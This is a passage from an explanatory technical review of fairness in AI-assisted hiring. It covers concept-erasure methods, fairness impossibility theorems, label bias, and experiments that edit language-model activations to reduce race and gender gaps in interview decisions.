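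The simplest way to reach zero is to give every input the same output, so Obliviator also trains the network to keep its output dependent on the original activation and, when available, on task labels such as profession. In each round, it trains a network, selects features of the output that vary with the useful information but not with the attribute, and passes them to the next round.

In tests by Akbari and colleagues, Obliviator reduced nonlinear classifiers to about chance on both gender and dialect, whereas the best earlier methods left them 8 to 14 percentage points above it. When Obliviator used task labels, erasing dialect reduced accuracy on the tweets only slightly. The loss was larger when the training sample was skewed, for example when 80% of the happy tweets but 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. A recruiter would face the same difficulty if the rate of competence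 in the example résumés differed by race.

The loss also depends on the model that produced the activations. With profession labels, erasing gender from the activations of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model only slightly reduced accuracy in predicting profession. Akbari and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the conflict between erasing gender and predicting profession comes partly from how a model learned to represent them.

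Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a conditional autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an activation into a code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the code and the group label. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC between the code and the group

Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code needs to contain only the other information required to rebuild the activation. In the four-résumé example, the code can be the first number, z. If the label c is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, the decoder can return (z, c·z), which is the original activation.

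The table compares the methods on BERT's activations for the biographies. Simai and colleagues, who developed the autoencoder, reported the figures for it and for Obliviator. The rest come from Saillenfest and Lemberger. The two teams used different classifiers, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Method | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4% | 80.0% |
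| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The autoencoder used no profession labels, yet it lost only about 6 points on profession here, far less than the others. Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for each method they ran, so a typical run may do somewhat worse. With activations from a small Llama model, gender accuracy was still 63% at the reported setting.

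On tweets, the autoencoder reduced the accuracy of dialect prediction to within about one point of guessing in one dataset. In the other, the strongest classifier in an additional set of tests identified the dialect correctly 57.3% of the time, about 7 points above guessing. Simai and colleagues also compared the methods' sentiment accuracy at settings where the rates of predicted sentiment differed by about 3 percentage points between dialects. It was roughly 69% with the autoencoder, 67% with Obliviator using sentiment labels and 60% with Obliviator without them.

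They also tested independence directly, using a statistical test that should wrongly report dependence in about one sample out of 20. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test found no dependence in any of the 20 samples from each dataset. With 5,000, it found dependence in 13 samples from one dataset and 10 from the other. The edit therefore made dialect much harder to detect but did not remove it completely.

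The recruiter can't edit her competence vector directly with either Obliviator or the autoencoder, because both output codes in a new space. She would have to extract a new vector from edited activations. With the autoencoder, she could also decode everyone's code with the same group label, which returns activations in the original space, and score those with her old vector. This works only as well as the erasure does. When Simai and colleagues decoded Llama-2-7B's activations with the opposite gender label, a new classifier could still recover the original gender 63.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. Accuracy on profession fell from 56.2% to 49.5%. Doing this at every token also made the model's writing noticeably less fluent, because small reconstruction errors accumulated.

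### Guarantees that depend on untestable assumptions

The recruiter can compute the group averages and estimate the sampling error, so it is comparatively easy to check whether the averages are equal. The stronger guarantees require conditions that no one can confirm on real activations.

For Obliviator, LEOPARD and the autoencoder, the central condition is that the activations and the group are independent in the whole population. A sample can show dependence, as the 5,000 tweets did, but it cannot prove independence, and classifiers' failure to predict the group is even weaker evidence of it. Akbari and colleagues also assume that any dependence is smooth enough for their measure to detect in a finite sample. Without some such limit, a sufficiently complicated function could fit a pattern in any sample, even when the activations and the group are independent.

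The perfect edits of Chowdhury and colleagues require that each activation belong to only one group and that the probability of every activation be known. The text embeddings in their test on religion have 3,072 numbers each, too many for any realistic sample to show how likely each combination is. It is also doubtful that each activation belongs to only one group in the case of dialect. The 88% accuracy on unedited tweets could mean that the groups overlap or that the classifier was not good enough, and the data do not show which.

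Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder rebuilds every activation exactly and the code is independent of the group, then no other edit that fully erases the group can keep more information. The proof assumes that each activation combines the attribute with other content that is independent of it, though nobody observes this content directly. In simulations where part of this content was correlated with the attribute, erasure still worked, but that part became gradually harder to recover.

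Even when all the conditions hold, the theorems limit how much information survives but not which information. In the four-résumé example, one can keep the second number instead of the first. It has the same distribution in both groups, and together with the group label it is enough to rebuild the activation. But the second number equals competence in group A and the opposite of competence in group B. A score based on it would have the same distribution in both groups, yet it would rank competent members of group A at the top and competent members of group B at the bottom.

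The autoencoder's results on profession suggest that training does not usually scramble content so badly. A classifier that could not tell men from women would be unlikely to reach 74% if the code meant different things for each sex. With reliable labels for competence, the recruiter could check more directly whether competent applicants of every race still score higher than incompetent ones.

The assumption of independent content is very likely false for her résumés. Neighbourhood and college vary with race, and rates of competence may too. An edit that made the activations fully independent of race would have to remove some of the information about each.

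## Do equal average scores give fair decisions?

Projecting out the difference between the groups' average activations gives both groups the same average competence score. But the recruiter interviews everyone above a cut-off, and the share of a group that passes depends on how its scores are spread around the average.

### Equal averages with unequal pass rates

Suppose 90% of group A score −1 on the projected vector and 10% score 9, while 90% of group B score 1 and 10% score −9. Both groups average 0, but with a cut-off at 0, 10% of group A and 90% of group B pass.

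Other cut-offs favour group A:

| Cut-off | Group A passes | Group B passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −9 and −1 | 100% | 90% | +10 points |
| Between −1 and 1 | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Between 1 and 9 | 10% | 0% | +10 points |

If we multiply each gap by the width of its range and add up, we get 0.1 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 0. The same is true of any two groups with equal averages, because

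average of A − average of B = ∫ (share of A above t − share of B above t) dt

where t runs over all possible cut-offs. Equal averages therefore mean only that a group's advantages at some cut-offs balance its disadvantages at others. The recruiter uses one cut-off, so this balance is little comfort to the people who fail it.

More ordinary distributions can also produce unequal pass rates. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B. A cut-off at 0 passes half of each group. A cut-off at 1.5 passes 6.7% of group A and 3.0% of group B, a ratio far below the four-fifths that the rule requires. With these two spreads, the recruiter breaks the rule once she invites less than about a quarter of group A, and the problem is worst for the most selective jobs.

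Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, trained a neural network on US employment data and penalised it for any difference between its average predictions for men and women. The averages became almost the same, but the distributions of predictions still differed. The researchers recommend measuring the area between the groups' cumulative curves, which show the share of each group below each possible score. That area is zero only if the distributions match.

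Pooling different jobs can also hide gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a study of 4 million applications to 150 employers, all screened by one company's software. The software's recommendations passed the four-fifths rule when all the jobs were pooled, but 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a position where the recommendations for their group failed it. A recruiter who computes one projection from all her applicants and uses it to fill several kinds of job could easily miss the same problem.

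### When the groups differ in qualifications

Matching the groups' whole score distributions would equalise the pass rates but not necessarily treat equally qualified people alike. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, and that being qualified adds 1 point to the average score in both groups. If unqualified applicants average a in group A and b in group B, the overall averages are a + 0.6 and b + 0.4, which are equal only if b = a + 0.2. Members of group B must then score 0.2 points higher, on average, than equally qualified members of group A.

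Suppose the scores of qualified and unqualified candidates each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. In group A, qualified candidates average 1 and unqualified candidates average 0. The recruiter invites everyone who scores above 1.

| | Group A | Group B, same standard as A | Group B, 0.2 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants invited | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| Unqualified applicants invited | 2% | 2% | 5% |
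| All applicants invited | 31% | 21% | 30% |
| Share of those invited who are qualified | 97% | 94% | 89% |

Equalizing the average scores brings the invitation rates close together, at 31% and 30%. But qualified applicants in group B now have a 66% chance of an interview, compared with 50% in group A. Without the extra 0.2 points, qualified applicants have the same chance in both groups, but the invitation rates fail the four-fifths rule.

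Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive the general version of this conflict from one equation. For average scores it is

overall gap = p_A × (gap among the qualified) + (1 − p_A) × (gap among the unqualified) + (p_A − p_B) × (points that being qualified adds in group B)

where p_A and p_B are the shares of qualified people, known as base rates, and each gap is group A's average minus group B's. The example gives 0 = 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1. If all three gaps are zero and the base rates differ, being qualified must add nothing to the score.

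The equation also holds for pass rates at any cut-off, and therefore for whole distributions. So if an edit, even a nonlinear one, gives the groups the same distribution of activations overall, among the qualified, and among the unqualified, nobody can use the edited activations to tell who is qualified.

Approximate fairness is possible, at a price that depends on the base rates. For yes/no decisions, Smola and Smola prove that

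(gap in invitation rates) + (larger of the gaps among the qualified and the unqualified) ≥ (difference in base rates) × (how much more often qualified people get invited)

Under the same standard for everyone, the recruiter invites qualified candidates 47.7 percentage points more often than unqualified ones. The base rates differ by 0.2, so the gaps must add up to at least 9.5 points, which is exactly the gap in her invitation rates. Smola and Smola tested three older methods for learning "fair features" on income and criminal-justice data. All three satisfied the bound, but most settings kept far less useful information than the bound allows.

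Perfect erasure makes some mistakes unavoidable, and these also increase with the difference in base rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that at least one group's error rate must be at least half that difference, or 10% in the example. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a similar bound on the two groups' combined error.

### Why no score satisfies every criterion

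The best-known dispute over fairness criteria concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that similar shares of Black and White defendants labelled high risk went on to reoffend, so the label meant the same thing for both groups.

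Both findings can be correct, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with an identity that holds for any yes/no classifier:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × true positive rate

Here p is the base rate, the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so p / (1 − p) is 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. If PPV and the true positive rate were equal across groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 63% higher for Black defendants.

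Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that represent probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration.** Of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% have the predicted trait, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the trait get the same average score in both groups.
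- **Balance for the negative class.** So do people who lack it.

A score can meet all three criteria only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. It can come close to meeting them only if one of those two conditions nearly holds.

Smola and Smola add a third criterion, equal score distributions overall, and find that any two of the three conflict when base rates differ. In that case, a score with equal distributions both overall and within each class carries no information about who is qualified. A score with equal distributions within each class can have the same meaning in both groups only if it predicts perfectly. No score can have the same meaning in both groups and equal distributions overall.

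They also prove that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify a model as fair while the groups' data differ, even if their base rates are equal, because there is always another criterion that the model violates. The LEACE guarantee is a narrow exception because it covers the averages of all linear scores at once, but it does not cover cut-offs or qualifications. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that nobody can guarantee even equal pass rates for features designed without access to the population in which the decisions will be made.

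### Which criterion should the recruiter choose?

It is mathematically impossible to meet all the fairness criteria at once, and which to choose depends on what the decision is for. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, where the law may require them or an institution may want them, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Smola and Smola similarly suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring and equal error rates in criminal justice. The case for equal invitation rates is stronger if the difference between 60% and 40% comes from biased assessments or unequal access to training.

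One objection to equal rates is that an employer can invite the same share of each group while choosing carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The carelessly chosen people will tend to do worse in the job, which gives their group a bad record. If one group has more qualified members, equal rates can also hold some of them back.

The argument for equal error rates is that people who are alike in the relevant respect should have the same chance of being misjudged. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that non-reoffenders in a group with higher risk scores "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". But when base rates differ, the most accurate predictor generally has unequal error rates, so equalising them can make predictions worse for some groups. Equalising error rates also requires knowing who was really qualified.

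Supporters of calibration argue that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if it doesn't, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. In the recruiter's table, 97% of the invited members of group A are qualified, compared with 89% in group B after the edit. An employer who noticed this might discount group B's scores, which would undo the edit and perhaps do more harm than the original gap. But calibration is not enough for fairness either. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and still labelled far more Black than White non-reoffenders high risk.

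*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests considering which mistakes cause serious harm. Equal false positive rates matter when the decision is whether to detain someone, because a false positive means detaining a person without cause. Missed cases may matter more when a positive result only leads to further review. A résumé screen that leads to an interview is closer to this second case, since the interview can correct a false positive but a rejected applicant gets no second chance. I therefore expect equal true positive rates to suit the recruiter best, if she has trustworthy labels for who is qualified.

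### LEACE's test on professional biographies

*LEACE* tests how equal averages affect true positive rates, using a linear classifier that predicts people's professions from BERT's activations for the *Bias in Bios* biographies. For each profession, the true positive rate gap is the difference between how often the classifier recognises women and men who work in it. The summary figure is the root mean square of these gaps across professions, which gives large gaps more weight.

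| | Accuracy on profession | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

LEACE more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The errors also followed stereotypes less closely. Before the edit, a profession's gap had a correlation of 0.867 with its share of women, so the classifier was better at recognising women in mostly female professions and men in mostly male ones. After the edit, the correlation was 0.392.

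Refitting the classifier on the edited activations raised the gap again, to 0.158. The paper does not state which classifier produced the 0.084, but the contrast with refitting implies that it kept its weights from the original activations.

Both classifiers used the same edited activations, so the guarantee of equal average scores applied to both. Yet one had almost twice the gap of the other. This is possible because the guarantee holds only across all professions together, so male and female nurses can still have different average scores.

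Refitting searches for the most accurate classifier that gives men and women equal average scores. Holstege and colleagues' result implies that using a different projection to remove the same direction would make no difference unless training penalised large weights.

On this reading, equal averages account for the fall from 0.198 to 0.158, about a third of the improvement. The rest depended on keeping the original weights, which were not tuned to the edited activations. When trained for accuracy, the new classifier probably learned to use remaining clues that predict profession better for one gender than the other, though the paper does not test this. Anyone who projects out an attribute and then trains a new classifier should measure the gap again after training.

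### When the examples of competence are biased

True positive rates and the competence vector are only as reliable as the labels used to compute them. Suppose the recruiter builds her vector from the résumés of people whom past managers hired and rejected. If those managers discriminated, the vector represents their biased standard, a problem researchers call label bias.

Projection can remove one simple form of bias. If the managers marked down every Black applicant by the same amount, the concept vector contains a component against the race direction, which projection can subtract. But the managers may also have rewarded things that have little to do with the job.

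Let each activation have three numbers, for skill, membership of a rowing club and membership of a Black students' society. The managers gave as much credit for rowing as for skill, so the vector is (1, 1, 0). The racial groups are equally skilled, but rowing is 30 percentage points more common among White applicants, and membership of the society is 30 points more common among Black applicants. The mean difference is (0, 0.3, −0.3), and projecting it out gives

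(1, 1, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 1, −1) = (1, 0.5, 0.5)

The groups now have equal average scores, but the vector still raises the scores of applicants who row, and it now also raises the scores of society members. An unskilled applicant who rows and belongs to the society gets the same score as a skilled applicant who does neither. The projection has evened out the average effect of the managers' irrelevant preference across the groups without removing the preference.

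Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied label bias with 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the true scores. They added an average of b points to the men's scores and subtracted the same average from the women's. They trained linear models to predict these biased scores from text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole documents.

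To measure the resulting bias, they changed the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in each application and compared the predictions for the male and female versions. They show that

bias = bias with true labels + 2b × (change in the estimated probability that the applicant is male)

If the embeddings carried no information about gender, the last factor would be zero and the models could not pass on this kind of label bias. The factor was 0.91, so an advantage of one point in the labels added about 1.8 points to the difference between the two versions. With b at 2.5, a policy of admitting the top 20% admitted almost no women, and the true quality of the admitted class also fell.

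Removing the gender cues from the applications before embedding them did not hide gender. Given a random man's application and a random woman's, a model could still tell which was which 81% of the time, compared with 99.6% before. Isley and colleagues also made every number in the embeddings uncorrelated with gender, which is the condition for linear guardedness. This left a moderate difference between the male and female versions of an application. It also brought men's and women's admission rates closer together, although the men and women in the pool differed in relevant qualifications. The admitted class had lower true scores than with the best alternative. Isley and colleagues add that such balancing may be illegal in the United States, though legal scholars disagree.

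### Rubric embeddings

The best alternative in their study was a representation built to contain only what admissions staff consider relevant, rather than one that contains almost everything and then has gender subtracted. They worked with the staff to draw up 396 criteria, such as coursework, work experience and the content of reference letters. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored each application on these criteria, and the scores form the application's rubric embedding.

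Rubric embeddings revealed little about gender. A model predicting gender from them ranked a random man and a random woman correctly only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the gender cues made almost no difference to the predictions, even with strongly biased labels. Of the methods tested, admissions based on rubric embeddings also produced the most gender-balanced classes and the highest true scores.

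The comparison somewhat favours rubrics, because the staff who helped write the criteria work in the same admissions process that produced the "true" scores. The study also covers only one programme and uses artificial bias. Even with a rubric, biased labels can still give relevant criteria the wrong weights. Isley and colleagues simulated labels that favoured economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men. The rubric models showed no bias between male and female versions of an application, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the labels favoured these graduates more strongly.

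The recruiter could replace her competence vector with her own rubric, covering skills, certificates and relevant experience. If she also set the weights herself, she would not need the past managers' decisions. She would have to defend each criterion and its weight, including criteria that one group meets more often than another.

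## Does removing race directions make language models' decisions fairer?

So far the recruiter has computed the scores herself, with a vector she can inspect and edit. She could instead show each résumé to a chat model and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model computes its answer over many layers, and she has no single competence vector to correct. To remove the race direction, she has to edit the model's activations while it runs. Experiments on open models suggest that this can make decisions much more even-handed, but the result depends heavily on how researchers find the direction and where in the model they remove it.

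### Gaps that appear only in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on hiring decisions using 111 real résumés from IT workers, which Fuentes and Mueller later used too. They varied the names and pronouns on each résumé to suggest a Black or White man or woman, then asked a model to decide yes or no on an interview. The versions form counterfactual pairs, so any systematic gap in interview rates must come from the names and pronouns.

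Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another called for neither favouring nor disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups. The instructions seemed to work in bare prompts, where average race gaps were below 2 percentage points in all four open models.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, text from its careers page, the job's location, or an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Adding Meta's careers text raised the race gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to almost 12. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had average gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap reached 15 points with some combinations of model, company and instruction.

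Whenever substantial gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page, so that language does not seem to explain them.

The recruiter also could not find the problem by reading the model's reasoning. Asking for a short explanation before the answer reduced the gaps, but they grew again once the prompt called for the top 10% of candidates. None of the explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. In both explanations, the model praised the candidate's experience and criticized the résumé's format.

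### Affine editing step by step

Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the activations, using a method called affine concept editing. They took their race and gender directions from short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, which a language model had written for an earlier study. The directions thus came from texts quite unlike the résumés. At each layer, the procedure for race is:

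1. **Average.** Compute the average activation for each racial group, over all tokens.
2. **Scale.** Subtract one average from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation, so that noisy entries count for less. Rescale the result to length 1 and call it u.
3. **Find the midpoint.** Take the dot product of each group's average with u. The target b is halfway between the two results.
4. **Shift.** Move every new activation v along u until its position is b:

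new v = v − (v·u − b) u

They did the same for gender and applied both corrections at every token and every layer.

Suppose the group averages are (5, 3) and (2, 1), and the two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Dividing the difference between the averages, (3, 2), by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), and rescaling that to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 5.4 and 2.0 along u, so the midpoint is 3.7. The edit moves an applicant at (5, 3) to (3.98, 1.64) and one at (2, 1) to (3.02, 2.36), which both lie at 3.7 along u.

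Plain projection would move both applicants to 0 instead, far from where the model's activations normally lie. In early trials, this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The LEACE guarantee does not cover this edit. In the example, the two groups' averages still differ by (0.96, −0.72) after the edit, because u is not parallel to the mean difference. A linear probe could therefore still detect race after Karvonen and Marks' edit. The race and gender corrections can also interfere with each other if their directions overlap. Repeating the edit at every layer may partly compensate for these problems, but the support for the method is empirical.

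### How much the gaps shrank

The table shows the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates before and after the edit, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The gap is positive when Black candidates have the higher rate and negative when White candidates do.

| Model | Meta's text | General Motors' text, top 10% only | Meta's text, race signalled only by a college |
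|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 |

Every average race gap ended up below 2.5 points, and most below 1. Gender gaps also shrank overall, and the largest remaining one, in Mistral with Meta's text, fell from 6.8 points to 2.4.

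Some individual results differ from the averages. Under one of the four instructions, Gemma-3 12B's gender gap grew from 3.6 points to 5.4. Each rate used to calculate these gaps comes from only 222 decisions, so the 5.4-point gap amounts to twelve decisions and could partly be chance.

The edit also equalised invitation rates at a lower level in one model and a higher level in another. With Meta's text, Mistral went from inviting 34% of White and 46% of Black candidates to inviting 33% of both, while Gemma-3 12B went from 48% and 59% to 67% of both. Neither final rate falls between the model's original two, where one would expect it if the edit had only placed everyone halfway between the groups. The edit evidently changed something else about how the models judge candidates, and a recruiter with a fixed number of interviews would need to notice that.

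This experiment tests one of the earlier criteria, equal treatment of counterfactual pairs, but only on average, so opposite changes in individual decisions can cancel out. It does not show whether qualified applicants from different groups would have equal chances in a real pool, where their résumés differ in more than names.

### The college test

The last column of the table reports a test of whether a direction estimated from names also covers another proxy for race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line to each résumé saying the candidate was an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. They chose colleges of roughly similar standing in the same two cities.

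All four models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, by up to 7.6 points on average. The edit reduced every gap, even though the scenarios used to find its race direction did not mention such colleges. This suggests that the models represent a name and a college partly along the same direction, so removing one also removes some of the other.

A college can also indicate prestige, region or academic focus, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. They regard the success of the race edit as their best evidence that race was responsible, which is reasonable but not conclusive, since an edit at every layer might weaken the effect of many small details in a résumé. In Gemma-3 12B the edit overcorrected, leaving a gap in favour of the mostly White colleges under all four instructions. College is only one proxy for race, and nobody has shown that this edit would remove prejudice against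 a dialect.

Karvonen and Marks list other limits. They considered only two races and two genders, which left out Asian and Hispanic candidates and non-binary people, and they did not test particular combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. Their prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and real hiring has further stages.

### A learned race subspace that transferred poorly

A few months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had obtained much more mixed results in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They studied two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented applicants. Each college applicant's profile listed only a name, a grade average, and the number of clubs and strong recommendation letters. Each job applicant's profile listed a name, years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals. The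 names suggested that the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White.

Unlike the larger models, Gemma 2B favoured White applicants, admitting 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants with the same range of qualifications. Llama hired 83% of Asian applicants and 50% of White applicants. Instructions not to discriminate often made the bias worse, and several of them made Gemma reject every applicant.

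For each profile, Nguyen and Tan gave the model the same qualifications with an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name, counted yes as 1 and no as 0, and computed the standard deviation of the four decisions. The bias score is the average of these standard deviations over all profiles, times 100. It is 0 if the name never changes a decision and 50 if every profile gets two acceptances and two rejections. Unlike a gap between average acceptance rates, the score doesn't let opposite changes in different profiles cancel out.

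They used distributed alignment search to find where the activations encode race. This method copies part of one applicant's activation into another's and adjusts which part it copies until the model answers as if the second applicant had the first one's name. The resulting part, called the "race subspace", had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072. At the best layer, copying it produced the intended answer about 85% of the time in Gemma but less than 75% in Llama.

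They then edited this subspace at the last token of the prompt, in one layer. One edit replaced everyone's values in the subspace with the average over all races. The other projected the subspace out.

| Model and task | Bias score before | After averaging | After projecting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | 0 (rejected everyone) |
| Llama, admissions | 14.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
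| Llama, hiring | 26.8 | 37.8 | 0 (rejected everyone) |

Averaging reduced Gemma's bias by 38% to 58%, but it reversed Llama's bias. Llama admitted more Asian than White applicants before the edit and more White than Asian applicants after it. Its hiring rate fell from 83% to 20% for Asian applicants and rose from 50% to 85% for White applicants.

The zeros in the last column show that a bias score means little without the acceptance rate, since a model that rejects everyone treats all races equally.

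Nguyen and Tan also tested whether a subspace learned in one setting worked in another. In Gemma, the subspace from admissions reduced the bias score in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7. But when they presented the same college applicants as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging within the subspace cut the acceptance rate from 41% to under 4%. Transfer from lists to paragraphs worked moderately well. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the bias score fell from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the entire activation worked about as well, so restricting the averaging to the race subspace added little. In Llama, no transfer reduced bias enough to be useful.

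### Why the two studies disagree

Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and deliberately took their directions from one kind of text and tested them on another. The studies differ in so many ways that one can only guess which differences mattered:

| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Size of models | 12 to 27 billion parameters | 2 and 3 billion parameters |
| What they edited | One direction each for race and gender | 500 or 1,000 dimensions for race |
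| How they found it | Difference between average activations over varied scenarios | Training on decisions, with one prompt format per task |
| Where they edited | Every token and every layer | The last token, at one layer |

The method for finding the direction probably matters. Averaging over many scenarios cancels whatever does not vary with race, including the prompt's wording and layout. Training on a single format does not do this. Any subspace that changes the decisions in that format satisfies the search, so the result may include parts of the activation that represent the decision itself. This risk is greatest at the last token, where the model is about to answer.

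The size of the removed subspace probably matters too. Removing one direction out of thousands is a much smaller intervention than removing Nguyen and Tan's subspace, which makes up about a quarter of Gemma's activation. Removing a random subspace of the same size as theirs also made the model reject everyone in both tasks.

The smaller models may also represent race less consistently, as Nguyen and Tan suggest for Llama. Researchers could test this by applying Karvonen and Marks' edit to the two small models, on the same invented applicants. If the edit worked, the method would explain most of the difference, and if it failed, the models would be the more likely cause.

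*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) supports some of Nguyen and Tan's pessimism. Its experiments switch off individual features inside a model instead of removing a direction. This reduced gender bias fairly well. For race, some ways of choosing the features increased bias by more than 95%, and another barely reduced bias while badly damaging the model's ability to recognise names. The paper concludes that there may be no single edit that works for every attribute and task.

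### When decisions are equal but activations are not

If the recruiter tests her model with swapped names and finds no gap, the model may still contain bias to remove, as Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) argue in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*.

Gemma-3 12B evaluated 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name common among Black Americans and the other had a name common among White Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one.

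The activations still differed between Black and White names. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann computed the mean difference at the last token. This vector's length grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Even at its longest, it was only about 1% of the size of a typical activation.

To test whether the race direction could affect decisions, they added multiples of it, up to 40, to the activations of individual applicants. A multiple of 1 corresponds to the average effect of changing the name at that layer. They started with 32 applicants with White names whom the model had approved. In layers 18 to 24, pushing these applicants' activations strongly towards the Black average turned almost all the approvals into denials.

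Pushing denied applicants with Black names in the other direction, towards the White average, rarely got them approved. The same push also had little effect on approved applicants with Black names, so a large disturbance alone does not explain the denials. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has a hidden bias in one direction that it learned to suppress during training.

They also tested whether differences between names of the same race would have the same effect. They built new pairs in which both names were White or both were Black. The mean difference vectors from these pairs were much shorter and flipped far fewer decisions, which suggests that race matters and not just the letters in a name. But they added multiples of each vector at its original length, so the shorter vectors also changed the model's representations less. A stricter comparison would have given all the vectors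 the same length.

The experiment shows convincingly that Gemma-3 12B keeps information about race that can affect its decisions, but it is weaker evidence of a bias against Black applicants. A push 40 times as large as the effect of a name takes the model far outside its normal range, where race may affect its decisions differently, not just more strongly. Karvonen and Marks found that the same model favoured Black candidates by 10 points when given Meta's careers text. Either the effect of race depends on the task, or large pushes don't reliably predict the effect of a name.

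The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5-14B, where steering worked best on applicants with Black names and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable changes because the model stopped giving coherent answers before its decisions flipped.

Tripathy and Buckmann did not remove the mean difference, so their study does not show whether removing it would help. They also got the model to deny applicants with Black names by retraining fewer than 6,000 of its 12 billion parameters. Because they trained it explicitly to discriminate, this result mainly shows that the model can tell the names apart.

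Fuentes and Mueller found a milder version of the same pattern. Their three models hired all groups at similar rates, though expertise scores varied somewhat.

Karvonen and Marks give the best reason to worry about a model even when its decisions are equal. Models that were nearly fair with a bare prompt became biased when the prompt included a page about company culture, which is an ordinary thing for an employer to add. A recruiter should therefore test her model with the prompt she will actually use, and test it again whenever she changes the prompt.

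### Gender and other attributes

Cyberey and colleagues projected gender out of the activations of eight chat models, and their experiments also show how much the choice of direction matters. They asked each model which gender a sentence implied, rather than using labelled texts, and weighted the sentence's activation by how much more probability the model gave to feminine words than to masculine ones, or the reverse. They also subtracted the average activation for neutral sentences from every activation.

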